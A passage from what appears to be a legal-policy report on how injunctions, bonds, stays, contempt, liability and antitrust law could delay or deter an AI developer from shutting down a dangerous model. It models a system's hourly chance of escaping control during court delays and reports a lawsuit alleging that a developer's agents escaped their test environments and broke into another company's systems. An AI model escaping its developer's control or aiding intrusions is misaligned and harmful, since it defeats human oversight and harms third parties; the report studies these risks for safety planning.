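Without a bond, Galoob would probably have received nothing. In *W.R. Grace v. Local 759* (1983), a labor dispute, the Supreme Court said that a party harmed by an erroneous injunction has no claim for damages if there was no bond. The Seventh Circuit had already said in 1973 that, as a general rule, damages cannot exceed the bond. According to Justia's summary, a much older Supreme Court case from Louisiana limits the rule to plaintiffs who acted without malice.

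Because of the cap, plaintiffs know in advance how much they could lose by asking for an order. But a defendant's protection then depends on the amount the judge sets, which is often zero. In the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Judge Trina Thompson barred OpenAI from using the name "io" for its devices and required no bond because OpenAI hadn't asked for one. OpenAI could therefore win at trial and collect nothing for the time it spent under the injunction.

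Asking for too large a bond can also fail. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a web browser with an AI agent that shops on Amazon for its users. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney barred the agent from customers' password-protected Amazon accounts. Perplexity asked for a $1 billion bond, based on its market valuation, but Chesney required none. PPC Land (2026) reported that she refused the request because the order did not threaten the whole company, and Perplexity had given her too little information to value the part it did threaten.

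An appeals court threw out Amazon's injunction against Perplexity in August after finding that Amazon was unlikely to win, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Perplexity would probably have done better to ask for a smaller bond, in an amount it could document.

Judges are particularly reluctant to demand large bonds from environmental groups, civil rights groups and others who sue to enforce a public right. These plaintiffs often could not pay, so insisting on a large bond would in effect mean refusing to hear their request. Many judges therefore read the words "considers proper" as permission to set a token amount or none. The federal appeals court for the western states allows a judge to skip the bond if the defendant faces no realistic likelihood of harm. The federal appeals court in Chicago has told judges to err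 on the high side, because a defendant cannot recover more than the bond.

Like the lawyers for Tommy the chimpanzee, someone suing in the name of an AI system would presumably ask for little or no bond, since the system's operator would keep earning money while it stayed on.

### Harm to people outside the case

Suppose a model earns its developer a profit of $1 million a day, and the developer wants to retire it to free its processors for a newer model that would earn $1.5 million a day. A customer asks a court for a 14-day order to keep the old model running. The order would cost the developer $500,000 a day, or $7 million in total, so the judge sets the bond at $7 million.

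If the old model were helping criminals break into computers and doing $1 million of harm an hour, the harm would reach $336 million over 14 days. The $7 million bond would equal about 2 percent of that, and the victims could not claim any of it, because it protects only the party under the order. If the developer had no newer model to run, it would not need the bond money, because the order would leave it $14 million richer than if it had shut the model down.

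Judges sometimes order a company to keep operating where it is. In a 1970s case described by Judge Kenneth Hall, a union stopped Lever Brothers from moving its soap production from Baltimore to Indiana until an arbitrator had interpreted the labor contract. The delay endangered nobody outside the dispute, and the company stood to lose the savings it expected from moving, which is the kind of loss a bond covers well.

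If victims of a dangerous model sued the developer and won, the developer could try to recover its loss from the bond, so it should ask for a bond large enough to cover what it might owe them. But it would have only a few hours to estimate that sum, for a kind of harm with almost no history, and Chesney's response to Perplexity suggests that a judge might ignore the estimate. The developer might instead defeat the victims' claims by pointing out that a court had forbidden it to shut the model down, which would leave the victims with nobody to pay them.

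If a judge blocked a government shutdown order, a bond would cover the government's own costs, such as keeping an emergency team at work, but not the harm the model did to other people.

To make bonds larger, President Trump told agencies in a March 2025 memorandum, *Ensuring the Enforcement of Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65(c)*, to request security equal to the government's potential costs and damages whenever someone sought an injunction against the government. Agencies may make exceptions only in extraordinary circumstances. Senator Chuck Grassley similarly complained that judges routinely issue injunctions without the bond the rule requires.

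Opoku objects in *Trump Executive Order seeking to suppress lawsuits* that large bonds would make it too expensive for public interest groups to challenge unlawful government actions. Some supporters of large bonds want this effect. Law360's *DOJ Seeking Steep Costs To Make Challengers Think Twice* quotes Daniel Huff, a former visiting fellow at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, as saying that activists "can't post a $100 million bond." The memorandum binds agencies but not judges, who still decide the bond amount.

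If judges did demand such sums, a leading developer could still afford a $100 million bond to challenge a government order. Legion LegalTech, a small customer that sued over the June directive against Anthropic, probably could not, and Seth Brunell certainly could not. Large bonds would therefore screen out plaintiffs with little money, most of whom were unlikely to delay a shutdown anyway, but would not stop the developer, which has the best chance of delaying one.

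### Getting the order lifted

The quickest way to lift an order is usually to ask the judge who issued it. Rule 65 normally requires two days' notice, but the judge can shorten that, so a developer in an emergency should ask for a hearing within hours and send a sworn description of the danger. The judge may not have known about the danger when issuing the order, so lifting it need not mean admitting a mistake.

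If the judge refuses, the developer normally cannot appeal, because a TRO is supposed to expire before an appeal could finish. The Ninth Circuit explained the exception in OpenAI's trademark case, *IYO, Inc. v. IO Products, Inc.* (2025). It treats a TRO as an appealable injunction if the judge held a contested hearing and the order runs well past 14 days. The order against OpenAI met both conditions.

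An order that a judge issues overnight after reading one side's papers meets neither condition, so it is the hardest kind to appeal. Yet a few days may be enough time for a dangerous system to escape. Higher courts have some flexibility because they consider an order's effect as well as its label. The developer could also ask for mandamus, a command from a higher court to the judge. Courts grant it only if the applicant has a clear right to it and no other adequate way of getting relief.

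An appeal takes time, so the developer would also ask for a stay until it is over. Under *Nken v. Holder* (2009), a Supreme Court deportation case, the applicant must make a strong showing that it is likely to win and must face irreparable harm without the stay. The Court called these two factors the most critical. Judges also consider whether the stay would substantially injure anyone else and what the public interest requires.

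That emphasis is a problem for the developer of a dangerous model because the developer itself may lose little while the model stays on, and a bond is inadequate for much the same reason. The developer would have to stress its possible liability to victims, or persuade the judges that the danger to the public matters more than its own modest losses. A government asking for a stay would have an easier time, because judges tend to treat the government's interest and the public's as much the same.

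An appeals court can also grant an administrative stay, which suspends the order just long enough for the judges to consider whether to grant a longer stay. They can do this very quickly because they don't first have to decide who is likely to win.

| Case | Interim order | What a higher court did | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure | April 30, 1952: government must return the mills | Suspended the order | Same day |
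| Pentagon Papers | June 15, 1971: *New York Times* must stop publishing secret documents | Ended the restraint | 15 days |
| *J.G.G. v. Trump* | March 15, 2025: government must not deport certain Venezuelans | Canceled the order | 23 days |
| *A.A.R.P. v. Trump* | None: a judge had not ruled on a request made on April 18, 2025 | Blocked the deportations | Within a day of the request |
| *Amazon v. Perplexity* | March 9, 2026: Perplexity's agent must stay out of Amazon accounts | Suspended the order, then canceled it | 7 days, then 148 days |
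| *IYO v. IO Products* | June 20, 2025: OpenAI must not use the name "io" | Upheld the order | 166 days |

These are prominent cases, several of which reached the Supreme Court within weeks, so they probably make appeals look faster than they usually are.

A stay can be much faster than an appeal. In Perplexity's case, the appeals court took a week to suspend the injunction and almost five months to decide that it was wrong. Chesney had refused to suspend her order until the appeal was decided, but she delayed it for seven days so that Perplexity could ask the appeals court for a stay. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2026), the suspension came on March 16, the day before the order would have taken effect, so Perplexity could carry on as before.

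A judge could not easily delay the effect of an order to keep a model running. If the order started a week later, or a higher court suspended it for a weekend with an administrative stay, the developer would use the time to switch the model off. Appeal judges might hesitate to grant a stay that effectively decided the case. The developer could reassure them by promising to keep the weights, so that the judges could still order a restart if they changed their minds.

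OpenAI's appeal of its trademark order moved much more slowly. OpenAI appealed within six days, and the appeals court agreed in July 2025 to fast-track the case. Even so, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, IYO Secure Expedited Appeal Of ‘IO’ Trademark Ban Order* (2025) reported that the court set the argument for November, which it said was the next available date. OpenAI was only losing the use of a name, and judges would surely schedule an earlier argument in a case about people's lives.

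Temporary orders can also last longer because the trial judge is busy. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI embarrassingly pulls Jony Ive video, io announcement due to trademark suit* (2025) reported that Thompson originally scheduled the hearing on the longer injunction against OpenAI for October 7, 2025. The TRO was still in force in February 2026, when IYO filed the request that she eventually granted. In a separate dispute, Judge Eumi Lee temporarily barred OpenAI from calling a video feature "Cameo". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Temporary Ban on ‘Cameo’ Branding Extended in IP Suit* (2025) reported that she extended the ban by 45 days because she would not have a decision ready before it expired.

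*A.A.R.P.* shows how fast the courts can move. Lawyers for Venezuelans held in Texas asked a federal judge at 12:34 am on April 18, 2025, to stop the government from deporting them. He had not ruled by the afternoon, so they appealed. The Supreme Court temporarily blocked the deportations shortly before 1 am Eastern time on April 19. It later explained that the judge's silence for 14 hours and 28 minutes had the practical effect of a refusal because the harm was so imminent. A developer could use that reasoning to appeal if a trial judge left its emergency request unanswered, and so could a plaintiff trying to stop a shutdown.

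Fast appeals can lead to less careful rulings. In the Pentagon Papers case, in which the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War, the Supreme Court heard arguments on June 26 and ruled four days later. Justice John Harlan, who dissented, complained that the Court had been "almost irresponsibly feverish". Judges deciding overnight about an AI model would have even less time to understand the evidence, most of which would come from the developer.

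### New York and California

People usually bring personhood suits in state courts, which have their own rules. New York and California matter most, because New York judges have granted interim orders for animals and the largest American AI developers are based in California.

| Question | Federal courts | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long can a TRO without notice last? | 14 days, with one extension | No fixed limit; the judge must hold a hearing at the earliest possible time | Until a hearing within 15 days, or 22 for good cause |
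| Does the plaintiff need a bond for a TRO? | Yes, though judges often set it at zero | Only if the judge wants one | Usually only if the judge wants one |
| Does the plaintiff need a bond for a preliminary injunction? | Yes, though judges often set it at zero | Yes | Yes |
| Does an appeal by a private company automatically suspend an injunction? | No | No | Only if the order makes the company change the existing state of affairs |

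New York sets no fixed time limit on TROs, which helps explain how Justice Alison Tuitt could keep Happy the elephant in the state for 141 days. But a TRO can also be cancelled very quickly there. If a judge issued it without notifying the developer, the developer can ask that judge to cancel it without notifying the plaintiff. The state's appeal court can also cancel such an order.

New York also forbids TROs that would stop state or city officials from performing their duties under a statute. If the state passed a law letting an official shut down a dangerous AI system, a developer could not get a TRO from a New York state judge to stop the official from applying it, and would have to ask for a preliminary injunction, which requires notice. A federal judge could still issue a TRO if the developer had a federal claim.

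California's rule on appeals favors a developer that shuts down a model before anyone sues. If a state judge then orders the developer to restart the model, that order changes the existing state of affairs, so the developer can suspend it by filing an appeal. An order against switching off a running model only preserves the existing state of affairs, so it would stay in force during the appeal unless a court suspended it. Lawyers would argue over which kind of order a judge had issued, particularly if the developer switched the model off a few minutes before the ruling.

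### What happens if the developer disobeys

American law generally punishes people who disobey a court order, even if the order was wrong. A developer that expects to win would therefore still risk punishment if it switched the model off in defiance of the order.

The leading case is *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967). In April 1963, an Alabama judge banned civil rights protesters from marching without a permit. Martin Luther King Jr. and others marched anyway, believing the ban was unconstitutional, and were sentenced to five days in jail and fined $50 each. The Supreme Court upheld the punishments 5-4, ruling that the marchers should have asked a court to lift the order before disobeying it. Two years later, in another case from the same protests, the Court overturned a conviction under Birmingham's permit law because the law gave officials too much control over who could march.

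The Court in *Walker* suggested it might have excused the marchers if the order had been transparently invalid, or if they had gone to court and met only delay. A developer could rely on the second exception if it had asked for an emergency hearing and received no answer. California courts are more lenient. They let a person disobey an order and then defend against contempt by showing that the judge had no power to issue it or that it was unconstitutional, but an order that was merely mistaken would still bind the developer.

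*J.G.G. v. Trump* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, shows what disobedience can look like when hours matter. On Saturday, March 15, 2025, the government was preparing to fly Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador. Five of them sued at 1:12 am. Judge James Boasberg learned at about 8 am that the case was his, and at 9:40 he issued a temporary restraining order protecting the five for 14 days. Officials took several of them off planes.

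The other passengers were not yet protected. Boasberg set a hearing for 5 pm on whether to protect everyone in the same position. At 5:22 he paused it so that the government's lawyer could find out whether flights were leaving. Two planes seem to have taken off during the break. At about 6:45 he told the government to bring back anyone on a plane, and he issued a written order at 7:25. The planes landed in Honduras and then flew on to El Salvador, where officials handed over most of the passengers after midnight.

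A fast judge could therefore protect the people already named in the suit, but a defendant who moved quickly could finish acting against everyone else before the order or despite it. An AI developer could shut down a model even faster than the government could load a plane.

A month later, Boasberg found probable cause to hold the government in criminal contempt, although the Supreme Court had by then canceled his TRO because the detainees had sued in the wrong place. He gave the government a chance to "purge" the contempt, which the D.C. Circuit (2025) described as taking back custody of the prisoners or proposing another way to comply. Appeals followed, and an administrative stay that began on December 12, 2025 was still in effect in June 2026, when the D.C. Circuit (2026) agreed to have all its judges hear the case. They heard it on September 29, more than 18 months after the flights,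 and gave no sign of when they would rule, according to Associated Press' *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe* (2026).

An AI developer should not expect a court to be that patient. The government argued that prosecutors, not judges, should investigate crimes, and it controls the federal prosecutors. A developer has no such control, and a judge could start fining it within days.

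Those fines would probably be for civil contempt, which is meant to make someone obey, and they typically grow each day until the person does. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience, and a prosecutor has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant disobeyed willfully. If a higher court later cancels the order, civil penalties are generally canceled too, but criminal ones can remain in force.

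A plaintiff must prove civil contempt with clear and convincing evidence, which can be hard to produce if the order is narrow. On July 11, 2025, IYO accused OpenAI of breaking the trademark order with a new announcement on its website. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions at Hearing in ‘io’ Trademark Suit* (2025) reported that, at the hearing two months later, Judge Thompson repeatedly pressed IYO for clear and convincing evidence and questioned whether the announcement marketed actual products. She rejected the accusation. Similarly, an order against "retiring" a model might not clearly forbid a developer from pausing it for an hour to investigate an attack.

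A fine might not stop a developer from shutting down a model it was sure was dangerous. Suppose a judge threatened to fine the developer $1 million for each day the model stayed off, while the model would do $1 million of harm for each hour it stayed on. Over a 60-hour weekend, the developer would pay $2.5 million to prevent $60 million of harm. The judge could raise the fine or threaten to jail executives, and engineers who knew about the order could be punished too. But a judge who learned that the danger was real would have little reason to do any of this. The threat matters most to a developer that is unsure of the danger, because the developer would be punished for a false alarm and might get little credit for being right.

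Contempt also works better against a developer that has kept the model's weights, because the developer can end a daily fine by restarting the model. Courts do not normally use civil contempt to compel something impossible, so they would be unlikely to impose such a fine on a developer that had deleted the weights. The judge could still punish the deletion as criminal contempt. A separate order to preserve the weights, issued at the start, would make it much harder for a developer to benefit from destroying them.

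### Whether necessity excuses a breach

A developer that broke the order to save lives would probably argue necessity, the defense that someone broke the law to prevent a greater harm. American courts usually require that the harm was imminent, that breaking the law would prevent it, and that there was no reasonable legal alternative.

It isn't clear that a necessity defense would work. In *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001), a California group kept supplying marijuana to patients after a federal judge ordered it to stop, arguing that some patients needed the drug. The Supreme Court rejected the defense because Congress had already decided that marijuana had no accepted medical use. The Court also said it was an open question whether federal judges can recognize a necessity defense when no statute provides for one.

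A developer would have a stronger case than the cooperative, because Congress has never decided that a dangerous AI model should stay on. Its main problem would be showing that it had no legal alternative. If a judge was available by telephone, the developer could have asked for permission. If the judge had already heard about the danger and refused permission, the developer would be asking a court to excuse it for disobeying the judge, which *Walker* forbids.

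A necessity defense would be most convincing if a new attack started at night and the developer called the court, got no answer and switched the model off. The developer should then tell the judge immediately, keep the weights and offer to restart the model if the judge disagreed. Even if the defense failed, few judges would want to impose a heavy punishment. But the developer's lawyers could not promise leniency in advance, and cautious executives might wait for the court to open.

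### A suit filed on a Friday evening

Suppose a developer discovers on a Friday afternoon that its model is helping hackers break into other companies' computers. The developer wants to give its customers a night to move to another model before it shuts this one down. A payroll company that depends on the model sues in federal court in San Francisco, and the judge on call is willing to help the company.

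| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Friday, 5 pm | The developer tells customers that it will switch the model off at 8 am on Saturday |
| Friday, 7:30 pm | The payroll company files its suit and asks for a TRO |
| Saturday, 4 am | The judge orders the developer to keep the model running |
| Saturday, 6 am | The developer sends the judge sworn evidence of the danger and asks for an immediate hearing |
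| Saturday, 9 am | The judge hears both sides by telephone |
| Saturday, 11 am | The judge lifts the order or refuses to |
| Saturday, 1 pm | If the judge refuses, the developer asks the appeals court for an administrative stay |
| Sunday, 11 am | The appeals court suspends the order |

The timings are optimistic but have precedents. Boasberg issued his first order about eight and a half hours after the Venezuelans sued, also overnight on a weekend. In *A.A.R.P.*, the request went from the trial judge to the Supreme Court and got an answer within a day.

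If the judge insisted on the full two days' notice, the developer could not get a hearing before Monday morning and might have a ruling by 2 pm. If every request failed, the order would expire after two weeks unless the judge extended it. The next table shows the system's chance of escaping during the extra time, assuming an hourly chance of 0.1 percent or 1 percent.

| When the developer may switch the model off | Delay caused by the suit | Chance of escape at 0.1% an hour | Chance of escape at 1% an hour |
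|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday, 11 am | 3 hours | 0.3% | 3% |
| Sunday, 11 am | 27 hours | 2.7% | 24% |
| Monday, 2 pm | 54 hours | 5.3% | 42% |
| Two weeks after the order | 332 hours | 28% | 96% |

If the system has a 1 percent chance of escaping each hour, the developer's decision to wait overnight adds a 14 percent chance of escape, almost five times the risk from the suit if the judge lifts the order on Saturday morning. The wait also gave the payroll company time to sue.

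The developer missed its best chance to prevent the order on Friday evening, when the judge had heard only from the payroll company. With a lawyer and an engineer on call, it could have sent its evidence before 4 am, and the judge might have refused the order. Staying silent is risky. Boasberg granted his broader order partly because the government had not answered the claim that flights were leaving. A developer that will not say publicly why a shutdown is urgent, perhaps because it fears helping the hackers, should offer to tell the judge in private.

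The developer could also have switched the model off at 5 pm and spent the night helping customers move. The payroll company would then have needed an order to restart it, which is harder to get than an order to keep it running. If the judge had granted one anyway, the developer would have needed a stay from the federal appeals court to keep the model off. In a California state court, filing an appeal would probably have been enough.

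## Whether legal risk would deter a developer from acting early

A developer that switches a model off before anyone sues avoids most of the delay a court could cause. But it may hesitate if it expects to be held liable for the decision later. Colgan and colleagues, who studied how the authorities could stop an escaped AI system, say that legal concerns may make developers unwilling to act.

The worry about legal risk is greatest when the evidence is uncertain. Few people would blame a developer for stopping a model during an obvious attack, but a developer that acts on one odd transcript may shut down a harmless product that thousands of businesses rely on.

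### Claims over a shutdown

Customers are the most likely plaintiffs. They could sue the developer for breach of contract and seek the profits they lost while the model was off.

Standard terms of service weaken such claims. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 let the company suspend a user whose use of the service could harm anyone. They also cap its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms let it suspend a business customer's access if it reasonably believes there is a risk to its services.

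These clauses have gaps. OpenAI's clause covers harm from one person's use, but a developer may need to stop a model for everybody because of what the model does by itself. Under another clause, OpenAI can discontinue a service but promises advance notice and a refund of prepaid fees, and a sudden shutdown might break the promise of notice. If 10 million users each recovered $100, OpenAI would owe $1 billion. But its terms send most disputes to private arbitration and forbid class actions, so few users would find a claim worth bringing.

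Large customers can negotiate better terms, perhaps with a higher cap on liability. A contract also cannot limit the rights of people who never agreed to it. If a hospital's software failed because the developer had shut down the model it relied on, an injured patient might sue the developer for negligence. The patient would have to show that the developer had a duty to keep the model running, and a judge would probably be reluctant to find one if the developer was trying to prevent a greater harm.

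When Anthropic withdrew two models from all its customers in June 2026, Legion LegalTech sued the government, not Anthropic. That is only slightly reassuring, because Anthropic was obeying an order, whereas a developer that acted on its own judgment would be the only available defendant.

Shareholders could complain that a needless shutdown wasted their money. Many large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are Delaware corporations, and Delaware judges rarely second-guess directors who informed themselves and acted in good faith. Both are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against the interests of other people the company affects.

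Directors may run a greater legal risk by ignoring a danger than by acting on it early. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's supreme court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, after contaminated products had killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety.

Users attached to a model would struggle to base a legal claim on losing it. They can still put commercial pressure on the developer, as they did when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

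### The order to keep ChatGPT logs

A developer may also worry about destroying evidence. The New York Times and other publishers, which are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted it to keep ChatGPT conversations that might contain their articles. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything. The publishers asked again on May 7, and six days later her order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) required OpenAI to keep and set aside all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

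OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order affected users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and software developers who connected their own programs to OpenAI's models. It did not affect users of ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, or business customers whose agreements meant that OpenAI stored none of their data.

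OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider on May 15, and she refused the next day. She described a hypothetical user who gets around the newspaper's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to erase the conversations. OpenAI objected again in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), calling the order "sweeping, unprecedented" and a threat to the privacy of hundreds of millions of people. Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place on June 26, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported.

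The two sides eventually agreed to end the general duty to save new logs. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended it as of September 26, 136 days after it began. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and to continue saving logs from accounts linked to a list of websites.

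A judge can therefore act within a week of a request to stop a developer from deleting data, and the ban can last for months. But Wang did not require OpenAI to keep any model running. A developer that switched a model off and stored its weights and logs would fully comply with an order like hers.

In *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, Maatman, Donoho and Ryan advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion for particular users, regions or products. A developer with such a system could shut a model down quickly without losing the records.

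A court could penalize a developer for deleting those records. In July 2026 the publishers asked a judge to punish OpenAI for deleting conversation logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. If a company destroys electronic records to keep them from its opponent, a federal judge can tell the jury to assume the records were unfavorable to the company. A model's weights could be evidence too, since experts could use them to test what the model was able to do. A developer that expects a lawsuit over a dangerous model should therefore ask a judge before erasing the weights, unless the risk of theft is too urgent to wait for a ruling.

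### Stopping together with competitors

A developer that stops alone faces little antitrust risk. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade, and Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a company pausing by itself has made no agreement. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) takes the same view of a developer that pauses voluntarily under public pressure.

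The risk is much higher if competitors promise one another to pause whenever a model fails a safety test. A court might treat the promise as an agreement to limit output, which is usually illegal whatever the reason. Each company could instead sign a separate contract with an auditor who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead thinks that would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still halt another company's work. Competitors also need notice, verification and penalties to trust one another, and all of these help a plaintiff prove an agreement exists.

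Safety may not be an acceptable defense to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. A plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can recover three times their damages.

AI companies already face a lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow down. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four subscribers sued on September 18, 2026. Six days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and leaders of the other three companies had publicly agreed with him. The plaintiffs say a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object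 to a company slowing down by itself.

Amodei suggested that the government grant a narrow waiver for some safety discussions, but Congress and the Trump administration seem unlikely to agree. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. The administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted government guidance. One noted that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that harm competition.

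The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not plan to challenge a particular arrangement. ProMarket notes that the department sped up this process for medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic. It aimed to answer within seven days, which would be too slow for an emergency.

These problems affect a planned slowdown much more than an urgent shutdown, because the developer of a dangerous model can usually stop it alone. Competitors would need to act together if, for example, the same trick made all their models help with weapons. Even then, the first company to discover the trick could warn the others and let each decide for itself. Reacting to the same warning is not an agreement, although lawyers would probably want the companies not to discuss when to switch their products back on.

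### Lawsuits over failing to stop

So far, the most prominent safety suits against AI developers have accused them of doing too little to stop their systems. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped their test environment, and later admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and obstructing the investigation.

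California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it operates and give up profits from the practices at issue (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI developer has identified. It also said it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack.

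The state is also seeking civil penalties. These are at most $2,500 per violation under California's unfair competition law, so 80 violations would cost OpenAI no more than $200,000. But a judge could instead count every misleading statement that reached a ChatGPT user, and the total could then be enormous. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, in a case with hundreds of thousands of violations.

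Four days before California sued, four nonprofit groups asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. Their complaint cites cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' warnings that the technology might destroy humanity (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

The groups rely on the same unfair competition law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the groups list five practices as unlawful, including building AI systems that improve themselves and developing superintelligence. Unlike the attorney general, a private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property. The groups may argue that they meet this test because they had to spend money responding to the companies' conduct. California's supreme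 court accepted that argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

Their request is broad, and a judge may well refuse to halt a whole industry under a general business law. California's suit seems more threatening because it concerns a particular attack and has the state's resources behind it. Both suits are at an early stage, and neither would penalise a developer for switching a model off too soon.

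Some laws also encourage developers to act. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires leading developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A violation can cost up to $1 million. The law does not require anyone to stop a model, and its definition of a critical incident mostly covers events that have already hurt people.

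The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would be much harsher. It would impose fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order and up to $2 million a day for other violations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. A model that earned more than $7.3 billion a year would bring in more each day than the largest fine, so the fine alone might not be enough to make its developer obey.

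The bill could also slightly discourage early action. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) says that a company would have to report to the Secretary of Homeland Security within 15 days of using one of the shutdown capabilities the bill requires. A developer might hesitate to pause a system as a precaution if it had to explain the decision to a regulator and perhaps later to a plaintiff.

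### Comparing the costs

A calculation shows when legal risk would change a developer's decision. Let *S* be what stopping the model would cost the developer, *N* what leaving a dangerous model on would cost it, and *q* the probability that the model is dangerous. If the developer cares only about money, it should stop the model when *qN* is greater than *S*, which means when *q* is greater than *S*/*N*.

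Suppose a three-day shutdown would cost the developer $3 million in lost profit and $2 million in customers' claims. If the danger is real and the developer does nothing, the model will cause $500 million of harm, and the developer expects to pay $100 million of that. These figures are all illustrative.

| Situation | Cost of stopping | Cost of ignoring a real danger | Developer stops if the chance of danger is above |
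|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | $5 million | $100 million | 5% |
| Customers cannot sue over the shutdown | $3 million | $100 million | 3% |
| A large customer has a $45 million claim as well | $50 million | $100 million | 50% |
| The developer expects to pay only $20 million of the harm | $5 million | $20 million | 25% |
| The developer expects to pay for all the harm | $5 million | $500 million | 1% |

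In this example, protecting the developer from ordinary customer claims makes little difference. It matters more whether the developer will have to pay for the harm it fails to prevent. One large contract without a liability cap could make customer claims the bigger concern, so developers should avoid promising any customer that a model will stay on under all circumstances.

The choice is usually less stark than in the calculation, because a developer could pause the model for three hours while it investigates. The pause would cost about $125,000 in lost profit. Ignoring any customer claims, that would be worthwhile if the chance of danger were above roughly 0.1 percent.

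It also assumes that executives give a possible lawsuit next year as much weight as an immediate expense, which they may not. A shutdown cuts revenue immediately, whereas California sued OpenAI 128 days after the company's agents first stole secrets from Hugging Face, and any payment is probably years away.

### Evidence from product recalls

Manufacturers face a similar decision when they suspect a product is unsafe. A recall is expensive and may invite lawsuits, but waiting can hurt more people and lead to larger claims. The evidence on how liability affects when companies recall products is indirect, because a company can have several reasons for waiting.

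*Does It Pay to Recall Your Product Early?* (Eilert, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2017) examined recalls by carmakers. Companies took longer to recall vehicles when the problem was more severe, and delays hurt their share prices. Fear of liability could explain the slower recalls, since severe defects lead to larger claims. But severe defects may also be more complicated to investigate, and the study cannot show that fear of liability caused the delay.

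Research on medical product recalls suggests that a company's leadership considerably affects how soon it acts. *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* (Wowak, Ball and colleagues, 2021) examined 4,271 recalls by 92 companies between 2002 and 2013. Companies with women on their boards recalled products with the most serious defects 28 days sooner, a 35 percent reduction. All the companies had the same federal regulator, so much of the delay seems to have been a matter of choice. The study did not measure whether fear of lawsuits affected that choice.

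Legal caution can slow a company's response to a defect even when no one decides to hide it, as happened at General Motors. In 2014 GM recalled about 2.6 million cars with faulty ignition switches that could cut the engine and disable the airbags. Some employees had known about problems with the switch for more than a decade. Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM hired to investigate, found that some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any.

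GM paid far more for the delay than it would have paid for an early repair. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths, and in 2015 it agreed to pay $900 million to settle a federal criminal case. The threat of such losses did not make it act in time, perhaps because nobody inside the company had understood the whole problem. An AI developer whose engineers avoided writing down their suspicions could be just as slow to notice a dangerous model.

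### Laws that protect precautions

Lawmakers have long worried that people will avoid taking precautions if a plaintiff can use those precautions against them. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, if a company makes something safer after an accident, a plaintiff cannot use the improvement to prove that the company was negligent or that its product was defective. A judge may allow it for another purpose, such as showing that the improvement was possible if the company disputes this.

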